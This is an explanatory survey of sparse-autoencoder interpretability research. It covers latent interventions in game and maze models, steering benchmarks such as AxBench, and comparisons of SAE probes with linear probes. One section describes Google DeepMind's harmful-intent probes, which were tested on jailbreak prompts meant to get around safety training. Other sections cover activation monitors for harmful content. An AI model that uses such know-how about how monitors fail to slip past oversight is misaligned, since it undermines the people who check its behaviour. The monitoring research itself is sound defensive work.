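A positive g_t means the step was shorter than usual. The final score S_t is √2 times the difference between the average of g over the four steps starting at move t and its average over the previous four steps. If these averages are 0.6 and −0.1, the score is √2 × 0.7, or about 0.99.

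On the raw activations, the detector had an AUROC of 0.68 for illegal moves. It did best (0.76) on moves to empty squares that trapped no discs, and worst (0.60) on moves to occupied squares. With the cut-off that best balanced the two kinds of error, it caught 66% of illegal moves but also flagged 32% of legal ones. Cao and colleagues then measured step length between lists of SAE latents instead of raw activations. Several of the eight SAE designs raised the AUROC, and the best, a Gated SAE, reached 0.75.

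Rule violations are easier to detect from the SAE latents than from the raw activations, though a labelled probe is still far more accurate. The detector may not be responding to the broken rule itself. A move that traps nothing flips no discs, so the represented board changes less than usual, which could be enough to make the step shorter. OthelloGPT's own predictions would probably detect these moves much more reliably, because the model gives illegal moves very little probability.

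This unsupervised result also depends on labels in several places. The baseline needs games known to be legal. Cao and colleagues chose a common sparsity for the eight SAEs partly from the SAEs' coverage and reconstruction scores, which require labelled boards. They could identify the Gated SAE as the best only because they knew which moves were illegal. Someone looking for rule violations in a domain without such labels would have no way to tell which SAE was best, and might pick one that does no better than the raw activations.

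## Intervening on latents to see whether the model uses them

A latent can track a square on a board without affecting the model's next move. To test whether a model uses a latent, researchers change the latent's strength while the model runs and measure the effect on the output. Nanda and colleagues did the same with probe directions in OthelloGPT. When they edited the model's internal board, its predicted moves changed to match.

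### How to edit a latent

The basic procedure has four steps.

1. Run the model on a text up to the layer that the SAE reads, and encode the activation x as a list of latents f.
2. Decode f unchanged, put the reconstruction x̂ in place of x, run the remaining layers and record the output.
3. Set one latent in f to a new value, such as zero, decode the edited list and run the remaining layers again.
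4. Subtract the first output from the second.

*Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) explains why the edited reconstruction should be compared with the unedited reconstruction and not the original activation. Replacing the activation with its reconstruction already changes the output. If this lowers a token's score by 0.5 and removing the latent lowers it by another 0.2, comparing with the original model would wrongly attribute the full drop of 0.7 to the latent.

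The alternative is to add the reconstruction error back after the edit, as Cunningham and colleagues did with the sentence about Alice and Bob. Without an edit, the model then runs as it normally would. A simpler edit adds a fixed multiple of the latent's direction, regardless of the latent's current strength. Researchers call both kinds of edit steering when the aim is to change what the model writes. They can apply the simpler edit just as well to directions learned from labels, and so compare the two kinds of direction on the same task.

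If changing a latent changes the output as the latent's description predicts, later layers respond to the latent's direction. Switching a latent on shows only that the direction is enough to produce the effect, perhaps at a strength that never occurs in ordinary text. Switching it off where it was active tests whether the model was relying on it. A large enough change in almost any direction will disrupt the output, so a convincing test also compares the effect with that of random directions or other latents of similar strength.

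When an intervention doesn't have the expected effect, the result is harder to interpret. The model may not use the latent, or it may hold the same information in other latents or recover it from earlier tokens in a later layer. The edit may also be too weak, or the latent's description may be wrong, in which case the output may have changed in a way that nobody measured.

### Adding connections to a maze

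In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) ran such edits on models that solve mazes, where the true state is known, as in a board game. Each input lists the connections between neighbouring cells in random order, then gives a start and a goal, and the model has to write out the path between them. A connection takes four tokens: a cell, a linking symbol, the other cell and a semicolon. The training mazes have no loops, so each has exactly one solution.

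The two best models each had six layers and about 19 million parameters. One, nicknamed Stan, learns a separate vector for each input position and solved 96.6% of mazes. The other, Terry, uses rotary embeddings, which represent how far apart tokens are, and solved 94.3%.

In both models, attention heads in the first layer gather information about each connection at the semicolon that ends it. From the semicolon, they attend mostly to the tokens one and three places back, which are the two connected cells. Three of Stan's eight first-layer heads and all four of Terry's do this. If the grid were coloured like a chessboard, one of Stan's three heads would mainly handle the cells of one colour and the other two the cells of the other colour.

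Spies and colleagues then trained SAEs on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions did not measurably change the models' predictions, so the reconstruction errors that complicate work on large language models hardly matter here.

Finding the latents for each connection required labels. The researchers first compared mazes with and without a given connection, but this was unreliable because adding a connection can change the solution, and so many other latents. They then trained a decision tree for each connection on 10,000 labelled examples, to predict from the latents at a semicolon whether the model had just read that connection. For Terry, a single latent was enough. For Stan, each tree used two latents, one shared by all connections and one specific to that connection. A second SAE trained on Stan gave the same pattern.

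Spies and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to edit maze models with linear probes failed because a probe gives one direction per connection, and in a model like Stan, moving along that direction would also disturb the general latent. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by editing Stan with a probe.

They checked in two ways that the latents match what the attention heads write. First, they added up the heads' contributions for a connection and compared the total with the latents' directions. For Stan the agreement was excellent, but only after they subtracted 0.6 times the general latent's direction, a factor they chose to maximise the agreement. Second, they replaced a head's output with its average over mazes that lacked the connection, and the latent for that connection changed. Each head affected the latents for the parts of the grid it had seemed to handle.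 The second check is better evidence because it involves no fitted number. Terry's latents also changed, but without a clear division of labour between heads.

The researchers switched a connection on by setting its latent, at every semicolon, to the highest value they had seen, and switched it off by setting the latent to zero. An edit succeeded if the model then behaved as though it were in the altered maze. In one example, switching on latent 250 in the model Terry led it to use a connection between cells (1,2) and (1,3) that the input did not contain. The researchers tested each latent on 200 examples and scored only those that the model had solved before the edit.

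Switching latents on worked better than switching them off. For Stan, additions succeeded in 35% of cases and every removal failed. But the failed removals are weak evidence about Stan's latents, because testing a removal meant starting from a maze with an extra connection, and Stan could not solve mazes with more connections than its training mazes had. The evidence for the asymmetry therefore comes from Terry. Spies and colleagues suggest that the models rely more on the presence of a connection than on its absence. Another possible reason is that zeroing a latent leaves the two cells in the input, where later layers can still read them.

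Stan's 35% result is stronger than it appears, because Stan failed when an extra connection appeared in the text but could sometimes use one that existed only as an active latent. Its later layers must therefore be using connections from the internal representation and not only from the list. This is good evidence that the network uses a world model. Finding that world model required a labelled dataset for every connection.

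### Deleting latents for single words

Language models have no complete map to edit, so Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, chose latents whose expected effect is obvious. A single-token latent responds to one word and its variants, so deleting it should make that word less likely. They picked latents whose directions pointed clearly towards one token's embedding, the vector that represents the token in the model's input. They subtracted each latent's contribution wherever it was active and measured the change in the token's logit, its score before the model converts scores to probabilities. They used other latents of similar strength as controls.

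In 178 of the 208 combinations of layer, language model and SAE tested, deleting single-token latents lowered the matching token's logit significantly more than deleting the controls did. This is less surprising given how the latents were selected, since a direction that points towards a word is likely to affect that word. But the difference was still significant in eight of nine tests with controls that were equally well aligned with a token.

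In most cases the model could predict the word nearly as well without the latent, so "necessary" is a strong word for these effects. For latents that stood for ordinary nouns, about half of the total, the logit dropped by 0.063 on average, which lowers a token's odds by about 6% if the other logits stay the same. Only 13% of these latents changed the logit by more than 0.1. Latents for numbers had a larger effect, with an average drop of 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41%.

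The effect also depended on depth. In Gemma 2 2B, deletions in the last quarter of the layers lowered the logit 13 to 30 times as much as deletions in the first quarter. Early deletions did more to disrupt the layers that followed. Measuring only the final output can therefore underestimate an early latent's effect.

Results also differed between SAE families. Cho and colleagues deleted a latent and checked how highly its token still ranked among the model's candidates at the same layer. The token's rank number at most doubled for 96–98% of Llama Scope latents, compared with 62–71% of Gemma Scope latents on the Gemma 2 models. They conclude that Llama Scope latents are redundant, so other latents compensate when one is deleted. The two suites were trained on different language models, which could explain the difference. However, two families trained on the same Gemma models also differed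 on latents matched to the same tokens. A latent that seems unimportant in one SAE may therefore have a more important counterpart in another.

### Latents that matter but have no fixed effect

Deleting several latents together gets around some of this redundancy. Hoang and colleagues looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that were active on at least 90% of a task's examples. In one task, the model has to label texts using rules given in the prompt, such as "find" for texts containing both "produce" and "smell". Deleting nine such latents from a TopK SAE cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%, while deleting nine others with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Deleting the selected latents hurt performance more than deleting the controls in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three SAE designs.

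Hoang and colleagues then asked whether removing one of these latents always changes the output in the same way. Editing a latent always changes the activation along that latent's direction, but later layers can turn this into different changes in the logits, depending on the text. Of the 239 latents linked to the four tasks, only three shifted the logits in one consistent direction. In a separate group of latents that helped the model recall which country a city is in, 10,632 were active often enough to analyse, and 25 of those had a consistent direction. The criteria were strict and left many latents unclassified, so the small size of these counts matters more than their exact values.

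A failed attempt at steering is poor evidence that a model doesn't use a latent. For example, a latent that helps the model copy a word has to raise the probability of "apple" in one text and "car" in another. The model may depend on such a latent even though steering with it will not reliably produce any particular word or topic.

### When the effect does not fit the description

Edits can also show that a latent's description is wrong. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, steered Llama 3.1 8B with Llama Scope latents. Strengthening one coffee latent worked as hoped, changing the continuation of "My favorite drink is" from a margarita to coffee. Another latent, in a later layer, was described as "references to coffee" but also activated on "coffin". Suppressing it in a sentence about a funeral made the model write "casket" instead. The latent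 apparently represents the letters "coff", which a test on drinks alone would not have revealed. Ronge and colleagues also found that the results depended heavily on the layer, the strength of the edit and the context.

A latent's description can pass a steering test at one strength and still omit much of what the latent's direction does. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a latent in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B. Judging by the examples that activated it most, the latent represented disclaimers about being an AI and comparisons to humans. Without steering, 97.2% of the model's answers to introspective questions contained a disclaimer. Adding −200 times the latent's direction reduced the share to 61.1%, which seems to confirm the description.

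But the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice also rose from 5.6% to 100%, while the text stayed as varied as before. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the label describes an activation regime (the conditions under which the latent is normally active) rather than a causal axis (everything that moving along the direction does to the output). Part of the effect may have little to do with the latent itself, because a latent cannot be negative, so a large negative edit can push the activation well past the point where the latent is off.

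Their other main case, from Qwen3-1.7B, is weaker. Disclaimers were most common without steering (87.5%) and became rarer with steering in either direction. At +500, a contemplative, philosophical voice replaced many of them, but only 12 of 96 answers avoided repeated phrases and kept a varied vocabulary. The usual automatic checks for broken text, which detect loops and very short outputs, flagged none of the 96. A search through the 50 Qwen latents most associated with introspective answers found no further convincing case. Labels can therefore fail in this way, but nobody knows how often.

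Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also suppressed three Qwen latents at once. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three produced the outline of a recipe filled with meaningless codes in 7 of 72 outputs, compared with 6 of 2,400 for random directions that distorted the activations equally. Suppressing one latent twice as hard had this effect in 1 of 90 outputs. These counts are too small to be sure that the combination matters more than the strength of the suppression. In Llama 3.1 8B, suppressing one latent harder did about as much damage as suppressing three together.

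### AxBench and the simple baselines

These experiments test whether latents affect the output at all. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do so better than the alternatives. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, taken from the automated descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each concept had a latent that was supposed to represent it. Methods that learn from labels were trained on 144 examples per concept, some expressing it and some not. GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that expressed it.

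The simplest of these methods is difference-in-means. It subtracts the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it:

w = mean(x with the concept) − mean(x without the concept)

The method detects the concept by measuring how far an activation points along the direction w, and steers the model by adding a multiple of w to the activation. Wu and colleagues used each SAE latent and each linear probe in a similar way.

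A language model gave each steered answer three scores from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is their harmonic mean, so it is zero if any of the three is zero. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) later used the same scoring and gives some examples. With an alcohol latent switched on, the model correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against drinking too much. It scored 2 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, which gives 3 / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. With a China latent on, it answered a question about sights in Montgomery, Alabama, by describing Beijing, and scored 0.

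| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labels | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Asking the model to mention the concept steered it far better than methods that edit activations with a single direction, except for a new one that Wu and colleagues designed for the benchmark, which scored 0.543. LoRA, which trains a small set of extra weights, also steered far better than SAEs. Difference-in-means beat SAEs at both detection and steering with very little data. Linear probes were much better than SAEs at detection but worse at steering.

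A probe that detects a concept well can evidently still steer the model poorly, perhaps because later layers make little use of its direction. The same is true of SAE latents. Using labels to pick the best latent for each concept raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse.

That jump also suggests that many of the SAEs' errors in detection came from bad descriptions. If a description is wrong, the benchmark tests the latent on a concept it doesn't represent, while the other methods learn the concept from examples. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions caused some of the errors. The detection task was also rather easy. A classifier that used only word counts, not the model's activations, scored 0.914, almost the same as the latents chosen with labels.

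### What changed in the 2026 reply

Jørgensen and Hansen argued in May 2026 that AxBench had underrated SAEs, and wrote in their paper's full title that SAEs "*can* outperform simple baselines". Their method changed several things at once and brought SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B close to AxBench's score for LoRA, but still not close to prompting.

| | AxBench | The reply |
|---|---|---|
| Source of concepts | Automated descriptions of latents | Topic tags on Stack Exchange forums |
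| Latents tested | A sample of described latents | Those that best match a tag and affect the output |
| Edit | Add a multiple of the direction | Set the latent to a fixed value and keep the reconstruction error |
| SAEs | Less sparse | Very sparse, with an L0 of about 10 |
| Instructions per concept | 10 | 20 |

The most important change Jørgensen and Hansen made was in how they chose and named the latents. Users of Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of a post's tokens on which it was active, and predicted a tag whenever that share passed a threshold. They scored the predictions with a version of F1 that corrects for how common each tag is. They dropped tags with too few posts, removed latents with little effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best latent-tag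 pairs.

In their own comparisons, dropping the filter for effects on the output made only a modest difference, and so did using less sparse SAEs. Latents that the method selected steered better than random ones even with their original automated descriptions, so the choice of latent helped as well as the better description. They also list the choice of steering strength as a difference from AxBench, which they say used one strength for all latents. However, Wu and colleagues report choosing the best strength separately for each concept.

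The result improves the case for SAEs, but the two papers tested different things. AxBench sampled latents and relied on their published descriptions, as someone using an SAE without labels would have to do. The reply shows that some latents steer well when they are chosen using labelled data, but not that typical latents do. The method also did not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with Llama Scope latents.

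The claim that SAEs match LoRA is also weaker than it sounds, because the LoRA score comes from AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE scores come from the new tags, which are simpler. Prompting also scored higher on the new tags, so LoRA might have too. Jørgensen and Hansen point out that SAEs nearly caught up with prompting on whether answers contained the concept, which easier concepts alone would not explain. But the fairest comparison would be with difference-in-means, which also steers with one direction per concept. The reply does not include it, though the tagged posts would have been enough to compute those directions.

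## Latents and probes compared on labelled tasks

In AxBench, latents that researchers had picked using labels detected concepts nearly as well as linear probes. A researcher who has labels can also train a classifier on many latents at once, which is called an SAE probe. If an SAE has separated activations into meaningful parts, it should be easier to train a classifier on those parts than on the raw activations, at least in some conditions. Several groups have tested this prediction since 2024.

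### Why the raw activation should usually be enough

A linear probe with the same weights as any SAE latent would rank examples exactly as that latent does whenever the latent is on. The SAE computes its latents from the activation x, so they cannot contain information that x lacks, and they usually contain less because the reconstruction is imperfect. With plenty of labelled examples from the same kind of text as the test set, a probe on x should do at least as well as an SAE probe, unless the task needs a nonlinear rule, which several ReLU latents together can partly express.

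SAEs have a better chance against linear probes when labelled data are scarce. An activation in Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 numbers, so with ten labelled examples, infinitely many directions separate the two classes perfectly, and most of them would fail on new text. Sparse latents produce fewer accidental matches. Suppose five of the ten examples are positive, and a latent is on for a random 2.5% of texts. The chance that it is on for all five positives is about one in 100 million. If a latent is on for all five, those texts almost certainly have something in common, though it could be their length or format instead of the property the researcher wants.

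A similar argument applies when some labels are wrong or the test texts differ from the training texts, because a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents can fit fewer accidental patterns.

### 113 datasets and a quiver of arrows

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this argument on 113 datasets with yes-or-no labels. The tasks ranged from simple ones, such as detecting the phrase "living room" in a sentence, to hard ones, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on the front page. Most experiments used Gemma Scope SAEs on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where ordinary probes worked best.

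1. Run the model on each text, save the activation at the last token and encode it with the SAE.
2. For each latent, calculate its average strength on positive examples and on negative examples, and take the size of the difference.
3. Keep the k latents with the largest differences. The main experiments used k = 16 and k = 128.
4. Train a logistic regression on the strengths of those latents, with an L1 penalty that pushes unhelpful weights to zero.

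The SAE is trained without labels, but the probe on its latents uses labels to choose and weight those latents. The comparison is therefore between two supervised methods with different inputs.

The five baselines, all trained on raw activations, were logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours (which labels a text according to the most similar training examples), XGBoost (which combines many small decision trees) and a small neural network. Each had ten candidate settings.

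Kantamneni and colleagues used SAEs with about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million latents, choosing the one with the highest L0 at each size. In preliminary runs, probes on less sparse SAEs had performed better, while dictionary size hardly mattered. They based some of these choices on test scores, and this gave the SAEs a slight advantage.

They called their main comparison the "quiver of arrows". The quiver is the set of methods available to someone who needs a classifier. This person tries every method, picks the one with the best score on validation data and uses it on new text. They tested whether adding SAE probes to the quiver improves the final test score.

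Adding an SAE probe to the available methods can also lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression has an AUROC of 0.90 on both the validation and test data, while an SAE probe has 0.91 on validation and 0.88 on test. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get a test AUROC 0.02 lower than with logistic regression. Reporting the best test score among many SAE probes would hide such losses and count lucky results as improvements.

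With up to 1,024 balanced training examples, the procedure chose an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average test score fell slightly. The researchers expected this, so they moved on to conditions where SAEs seemed more likely to help.

| Condition | What varied | Effect of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average gain |
| Unbalanced classes | 5% to 95% positive examples | No average gain |
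| Wrong labels | 0% to 50% of labels flipped | No average gain |
| Shifted test texts | Eight datasets with altered test texts | Often worse |

For the last two conditions, they compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, because validation data that has wrong labels or comes from a different kind of text is a poor basis for choosing a method.

The result for scarce data is stronger than it looks, because Kantamneni and colleagues broke ties in favour of SAE probes. With very few examples, many methods had perfect validation scores, so the quiver mostly chose SAE probes, but it still did no better on average. SAE probes also lost when the researchers compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline, which helps answer the objection that adding several SAE probes gives more chances for a lucky validation score. The main results were similar on Llama 3.1 8B with Llama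 Scope SAEs.

In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels explain that SAE probes at first seemed to win on some very noisy datasets, but only when the researchers chose the better method by its test score. When they used validation scores, they could not reliably tell in advance which method would do better.

One result from a dataset with real labelling errors seems to favour latents. CoLA is a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, and "An example of these substances be tobacco" is labelled as grammatical. Three language models classified 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority answer differed from the label for 25% of them. On the sentences with apparently wrong labels, a single latent for ungrammatical text was more accurate than a probe on 128 latents, which was considerably more accurate than logistic regression.

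This is weaker evidence than it sounds. The classifiers were about equally accurate across all the corrected labels, so the single latent must have done worse on the sentences that were originally labelled correctly. Any classifier that fits the original labels poorly will also look good on the mislabelled sentences, where random guessing would be right half the time.

### A "living room" latent that fails in French

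The tests with shifted texts show one way latents fail. For the "living room" task, Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French. The best latent, which was described as being about mentions of living rooms, had an AUROC of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When they translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent activated most strongly on the English version and not at all on the French one.

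The latent seems to represent an English expression more than a kind of room. The Golden Gate Bridge latent in Claude 3 Sonnet, by contrast, also activated on other languages and on pictures. The description "references to" the thing could fit both latents, so only a test on unfamiliar inputs reveals the difference. Gemma may well represent living rooms independently of language, but this latent does not show that it does.

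Another possible cause was that the SAE probe relied on irrelevant latents. To test this, for each of three tasks, Kantamneni and colleagues took the eight latents with the largest differences and had OpenAI's o1 model rank them by the relevance of their descriptions. Keeping only the top-ranked latent raised the AUROC on shifted texts by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for another task, but did not help on the third. These gains are small compared with the drop from English to French. The ranking was also not very reliable, since the latent that o1 ranked last, described as about laboratory equipment, had the highest French score of the eight (0.65).

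High scores on ordinary test data can be just as misleading. The best latent for recognising places in Italy had an AUROC of 0.989, but its description, "names of researchers and scientific authors", was probably wrong. Another latent separated each of three news categories from other news with an AUROC of at least 0.988, apparently by responding to the length of the text rather than its topic.

### The dispute over pooling

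An earlier Anthropic study, *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (2024), had been more favourable to SAE probes. Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to separate harmful from harmless prompts related to bioweapons. SAE probes did about as well as probes on raw activations, or slightly better, on artificial prompts, but slightly worse on prompts written by people. The researchers asked readers to treat the work as preliminary.

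The largest gap was on artificial prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or encoded in base64, where the SAE probe had an AUROC of 0.96 and the raw probe had 0.90. This is the opposite of what happened with "living room". One possible reason is that the SAE had trained on a lot of extra biology text, which may have given it better latents for the subject.

Results also depended on how the tokens were combined. Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token in their main experiments, whereas Bricken and colleagues got their best results on artificial prompts with max-pooling, which takes each latent's highest strength anywhere in the text. For example, if two latents have strengths of (0, 5) on the first token of a two-token text and (2, 0) on the second, max-pooling gives (2, 5), which shows that both latents turned on somewhere.

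Raw activations are less suited to max-pooling. If they are (3, −1) on the first token and (−2, 4) on the second, max-pooling gives (3, 4). That vector matches neither token, and its individual coordinates have no particular meaning. Bricken and colleagues also max-pooled the raw activations in their baseline, so part of the SAE's advantage could have come from a weak baseline.

Kantamneni and colleagues therefore built a baseline that can use the whole text, called an attention probe:

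score = Σₜ aₜ(xₜ · v), where aₜ = exp(xₜ · q) / Σₛ exp(xₛ · q)

Here xₜ is the activation at token t, and the vectors v and q are learned in training. As in an ordinary linear probe, v is the direction the probe measures, while q determines how much each token counts.

They compared the methods on a random sample of their datasets, using 128 latents for each SAE probe.

| SAE probes | Baselines | Datasets on which SAE probes won |
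|---|---|---|
| Last token | Last token | 2.2% |
| Max-pooled | Last token | 19.6% |
| Better of last token and max-pooled | Better of last token and attention probe | 8.7% |

More than half of the apparent advantage disappeared once the baselines could also use the whole text. These percentages come from small counts. They fit 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46 datasets, but the paper describes a sample of 60, so the count may exclude some datasets.

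Anthropic's dataset may be one of the few on which SAE probes really perform better. Kantamneni and colleagues could not check because they did not have access to it.

### Harmful intent at Google DeepMind

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which studied a single task in more depth. The task was to detect harmful intent in prompts to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions designed to get around a model's safety training.

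They trained on 4,046 prompts and tested on 3,850 from other sources, with jailbreaks that had not appeared in training. They also included harmless prompts that contain harmful text, such as instructions to repeat a dangerous request in capital letters. A classifier that only detects dangerous words would fail on these. The team expected a few good latents to capture the prompt's intent rather than the accidental patterns that a probe on the full activation might learn.

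The ordinary linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the new kinds of prompt. The best single latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents together fitted the training data and did well on similar prompts, but were clearly worse on the new ones. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Besides the limit on the number of latents, another problem was that the SAE's reconstruction loses information that hardly matters on familiar prompts but helps on unfamiliar ones. When Smith and colleagues trained a linear probe on the whole reconstruction, its AUROC was only 0.002 lower than the raw probe's on the familiar prompts but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar ones. After the extra training on chat data, the gap on unfamiliar prompts was still 0.039.

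They suggested that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or that the SAE may have failed to learn the right ones. The SAE may also capture the accidental patterns in its latents as well as it captures the real signal, in which case using few latents gives no protection against those patterns.

Two features of the experiment put SAEs at a disadvantage. The linear probe's score was so close to perfect that SAE probes could hardly score higher. The team had also used the SAEs to find and correct unintended differences between the two classes, which probably helped the linear probe too. For example, one latent for question marks separated the classes well because all the questions were in the harmless set.

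The Google DeepMind team decided to put less effort into fundamental SAE research for the time being, based on several studies, including AxBench and the work of Kantamneni and colleagues. It did not conclude that SAEs were useless, and Google DeepMind kept training them, releasing Gemma Scope 2 nine months later.

### Studies in which SAE probes did better

OpenAI's results were more favourable to SAEs. In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) trained an SAE with about 512,000 latents on GPT-4o. They compared classifiers for harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions and the sentiment of film reviews. Max-pooled SAE probes generally beat linear probes on the last token. Sentiment was an exception when labelled data were scarce, probably because the last token contained most of the information.

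A third method, prompted probing, did even better with few examples. It adds a question after the text, such as whether the text contains violence, and trains a linear probe on the model's activation at the end of the question. The question may concentrate the relevant information in one place, but processing it requires more computation for each text. Tillman and Mossing recommend SAE probes when prompted probing would take too much computation.

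Tillman and Mossing also tested how well the harassment and violence probes carried over from English to other languages and from single messages to conversations. In two of these four cases, SAE probes did worse after the change than last-token probes that had performed equally well on familiar data. The weakness was clearest when the language changed, which fits the "living room" result. The tests did not include an attention probe, so the SAE probes may have done better elsewhere because they used every token.

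The same doubt applies to Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*. They summed each latent's activation over all the tokens in a text, recorded only whether the total exceeded 1, and trained a logistic regression on these binary values for the entire dictionary. On toxic text in several languages, this SAE probe had F1 scores of about 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for a probe on raw activations, but the raw probe used only the last token. When they trained the SAE probe on English and tested it on other languages, its F1 was 15–20% lower than when they trained it on the test language.

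Kantamneni and colleagues tried recording only whether each max-pooled latent was above 1, and this made their SAE probes worse. The two studies also differ in their tasks, classifiers and choice of latents, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling.

In another experiment, Gallifant and colleagues predicted whether the chat version of Gemma 2 9B would answer a question correctly. Latents from the much smaller Gemma 2 2B worked nearly as well as the larger model's own latents, and sometimes better. They see this as a promising sign that small models could be used to monitor large ones. The result also suggests that the classifier mostly detects how hard a question is, rather than anything specific to the larger model's internal state.

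The strongest case for SAE probes comes from a commercial system. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a filter for personal information in messages to AI agents run by Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. For privacy reasons, Goodfire could train only on artificial messages, but the filter had to work on real ones in English and Japanese. It ran each message through Llama 3.1 8B and classified every token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these.

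On real messages, SAE probes found more of the personal information than probes on raw activations did, and their performance fell less between artificial and real data. They also beat attention probes, even though Goodfire had tried many versions of those, so this result is harder to dismiss than the ones from OpenAI and from Gallifant and colleagues. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its results differ from earlier ones. The change from artificial to real data may have been larger than the changes in other studies. The SAE had only 32,768 latents, so fewer of them may have been over-specific. The task was to classify tokens instead of whole texts. Much of the text was also in Japanese, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. On English text alone, SAE probes did not beat activation probes.

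The choice of classifier may also have helped the latents. Goodfire used the classifier that worked best for each input, which was a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. Both are built from decision trees, which usually split the data on one input at a time. That suits latents better than the coordinates of an activation, because each latent may have a meaning. Goodfire also had a commercial interest in the outcome.

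DeBERTa, a smaller language model that Goodfire had fine-tuned for the task, found as much of the personal information as the SAE probes did when matches had to be exact, and more when partial matches counted. Goodfire's argument for probes is that one copy of Llama can support many of them with little extra computation, which is equally true of probes on raw activations.

### Newer SAEs and the information they lose

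Newer SAE designs have not clearly closed the gap. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. The newer designs made slightly better probes, but the trend was not statistically significant.

*SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations built from known features, so a failure there cannot be explained by researchers choosing concepts the model does not represent. The best SAE design, a Matryoshka SAE with BatchTopK, had an F1 of about 0.88, while linear probes averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features. The SAEs recovered the known directions less cleanly than the probes, which were trained with labels.

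Some of the information ends up in the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues found that classifiers trained on this error alone did about as well as those trained on latents or raw activations. They suspected that shrinkage left traces of every latent in the error.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measured the loss for one published probe by its margin, the distance between its scores and the cut-off between the two answers. Only 26% of the margin remained when the probe was applied to the SAE's reconstruction, and the other 74% was in the reconstruction error. Removing 50 selected latents changed 32.7% of the probe's predictions on the reconstruction but only 2.1% on the raw activation. A list of latents that seems to explain a probe may therefore explain very little of what the probe detects in the model.

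In other cases the information is preserved but spread over many latents. *Probing and steering biology across Boltz-1s trunk-diffusion boundary* (2026) compared the methods on a model that predicts the shapes of proteins. For helices, a common structure, a linear probe had an F1 of 0.85 and the best single latent had 0.73. For strands, another common structure, the scores were 0.82 and 0.51. A probe on all the latents reached about 97% of the linear probe's F1 in the main part of the model, and about 82% in the part that generates the final shape. On board games, too, a group of latents could recover the contents of a square that no single latent tracked well.

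SAEs still seem most likely to help on very small datasets, but there is little evidence so far that they do. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained several kinds of probe to detect spam and dishonest answers from as few as one positive example. Their SAE probes used 1,024 latents, and a larger, sparser dictionary for Gemma 2 9B did worse than a smaller one. With one to ten positive examples, adding many negative examples, which are easy to collect, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by about 0.05 on average.

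The results of such comparisons also depend on the benchmark. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) describes a transformation of raw activations that is applied before training any SAE. It improved scores on one probing benchmark at both layers tested, but on another it made little difference at one layer and helped only slightly at the other. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), probes on five latents scored only 3–8% lower when parts of the SAE kept their random starting values, so it is unclear how much these scores depend on what the SAE has learned.

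### Whether a perfect SAE would win

A comment on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* argues that even a perfect SAE, with exactly one latent for every feature at a layer and no reconstruction error, might lose these comparisons. The researchers used the same layer for every task, but for some tasks the model may represent the relevant property only at another layer. Other tasks may depend on hundreds of features, while the SAE probe can use only 16 or 128 latents. In both cases, a probe on the full activation can still do fairly well by combining many weak clues.

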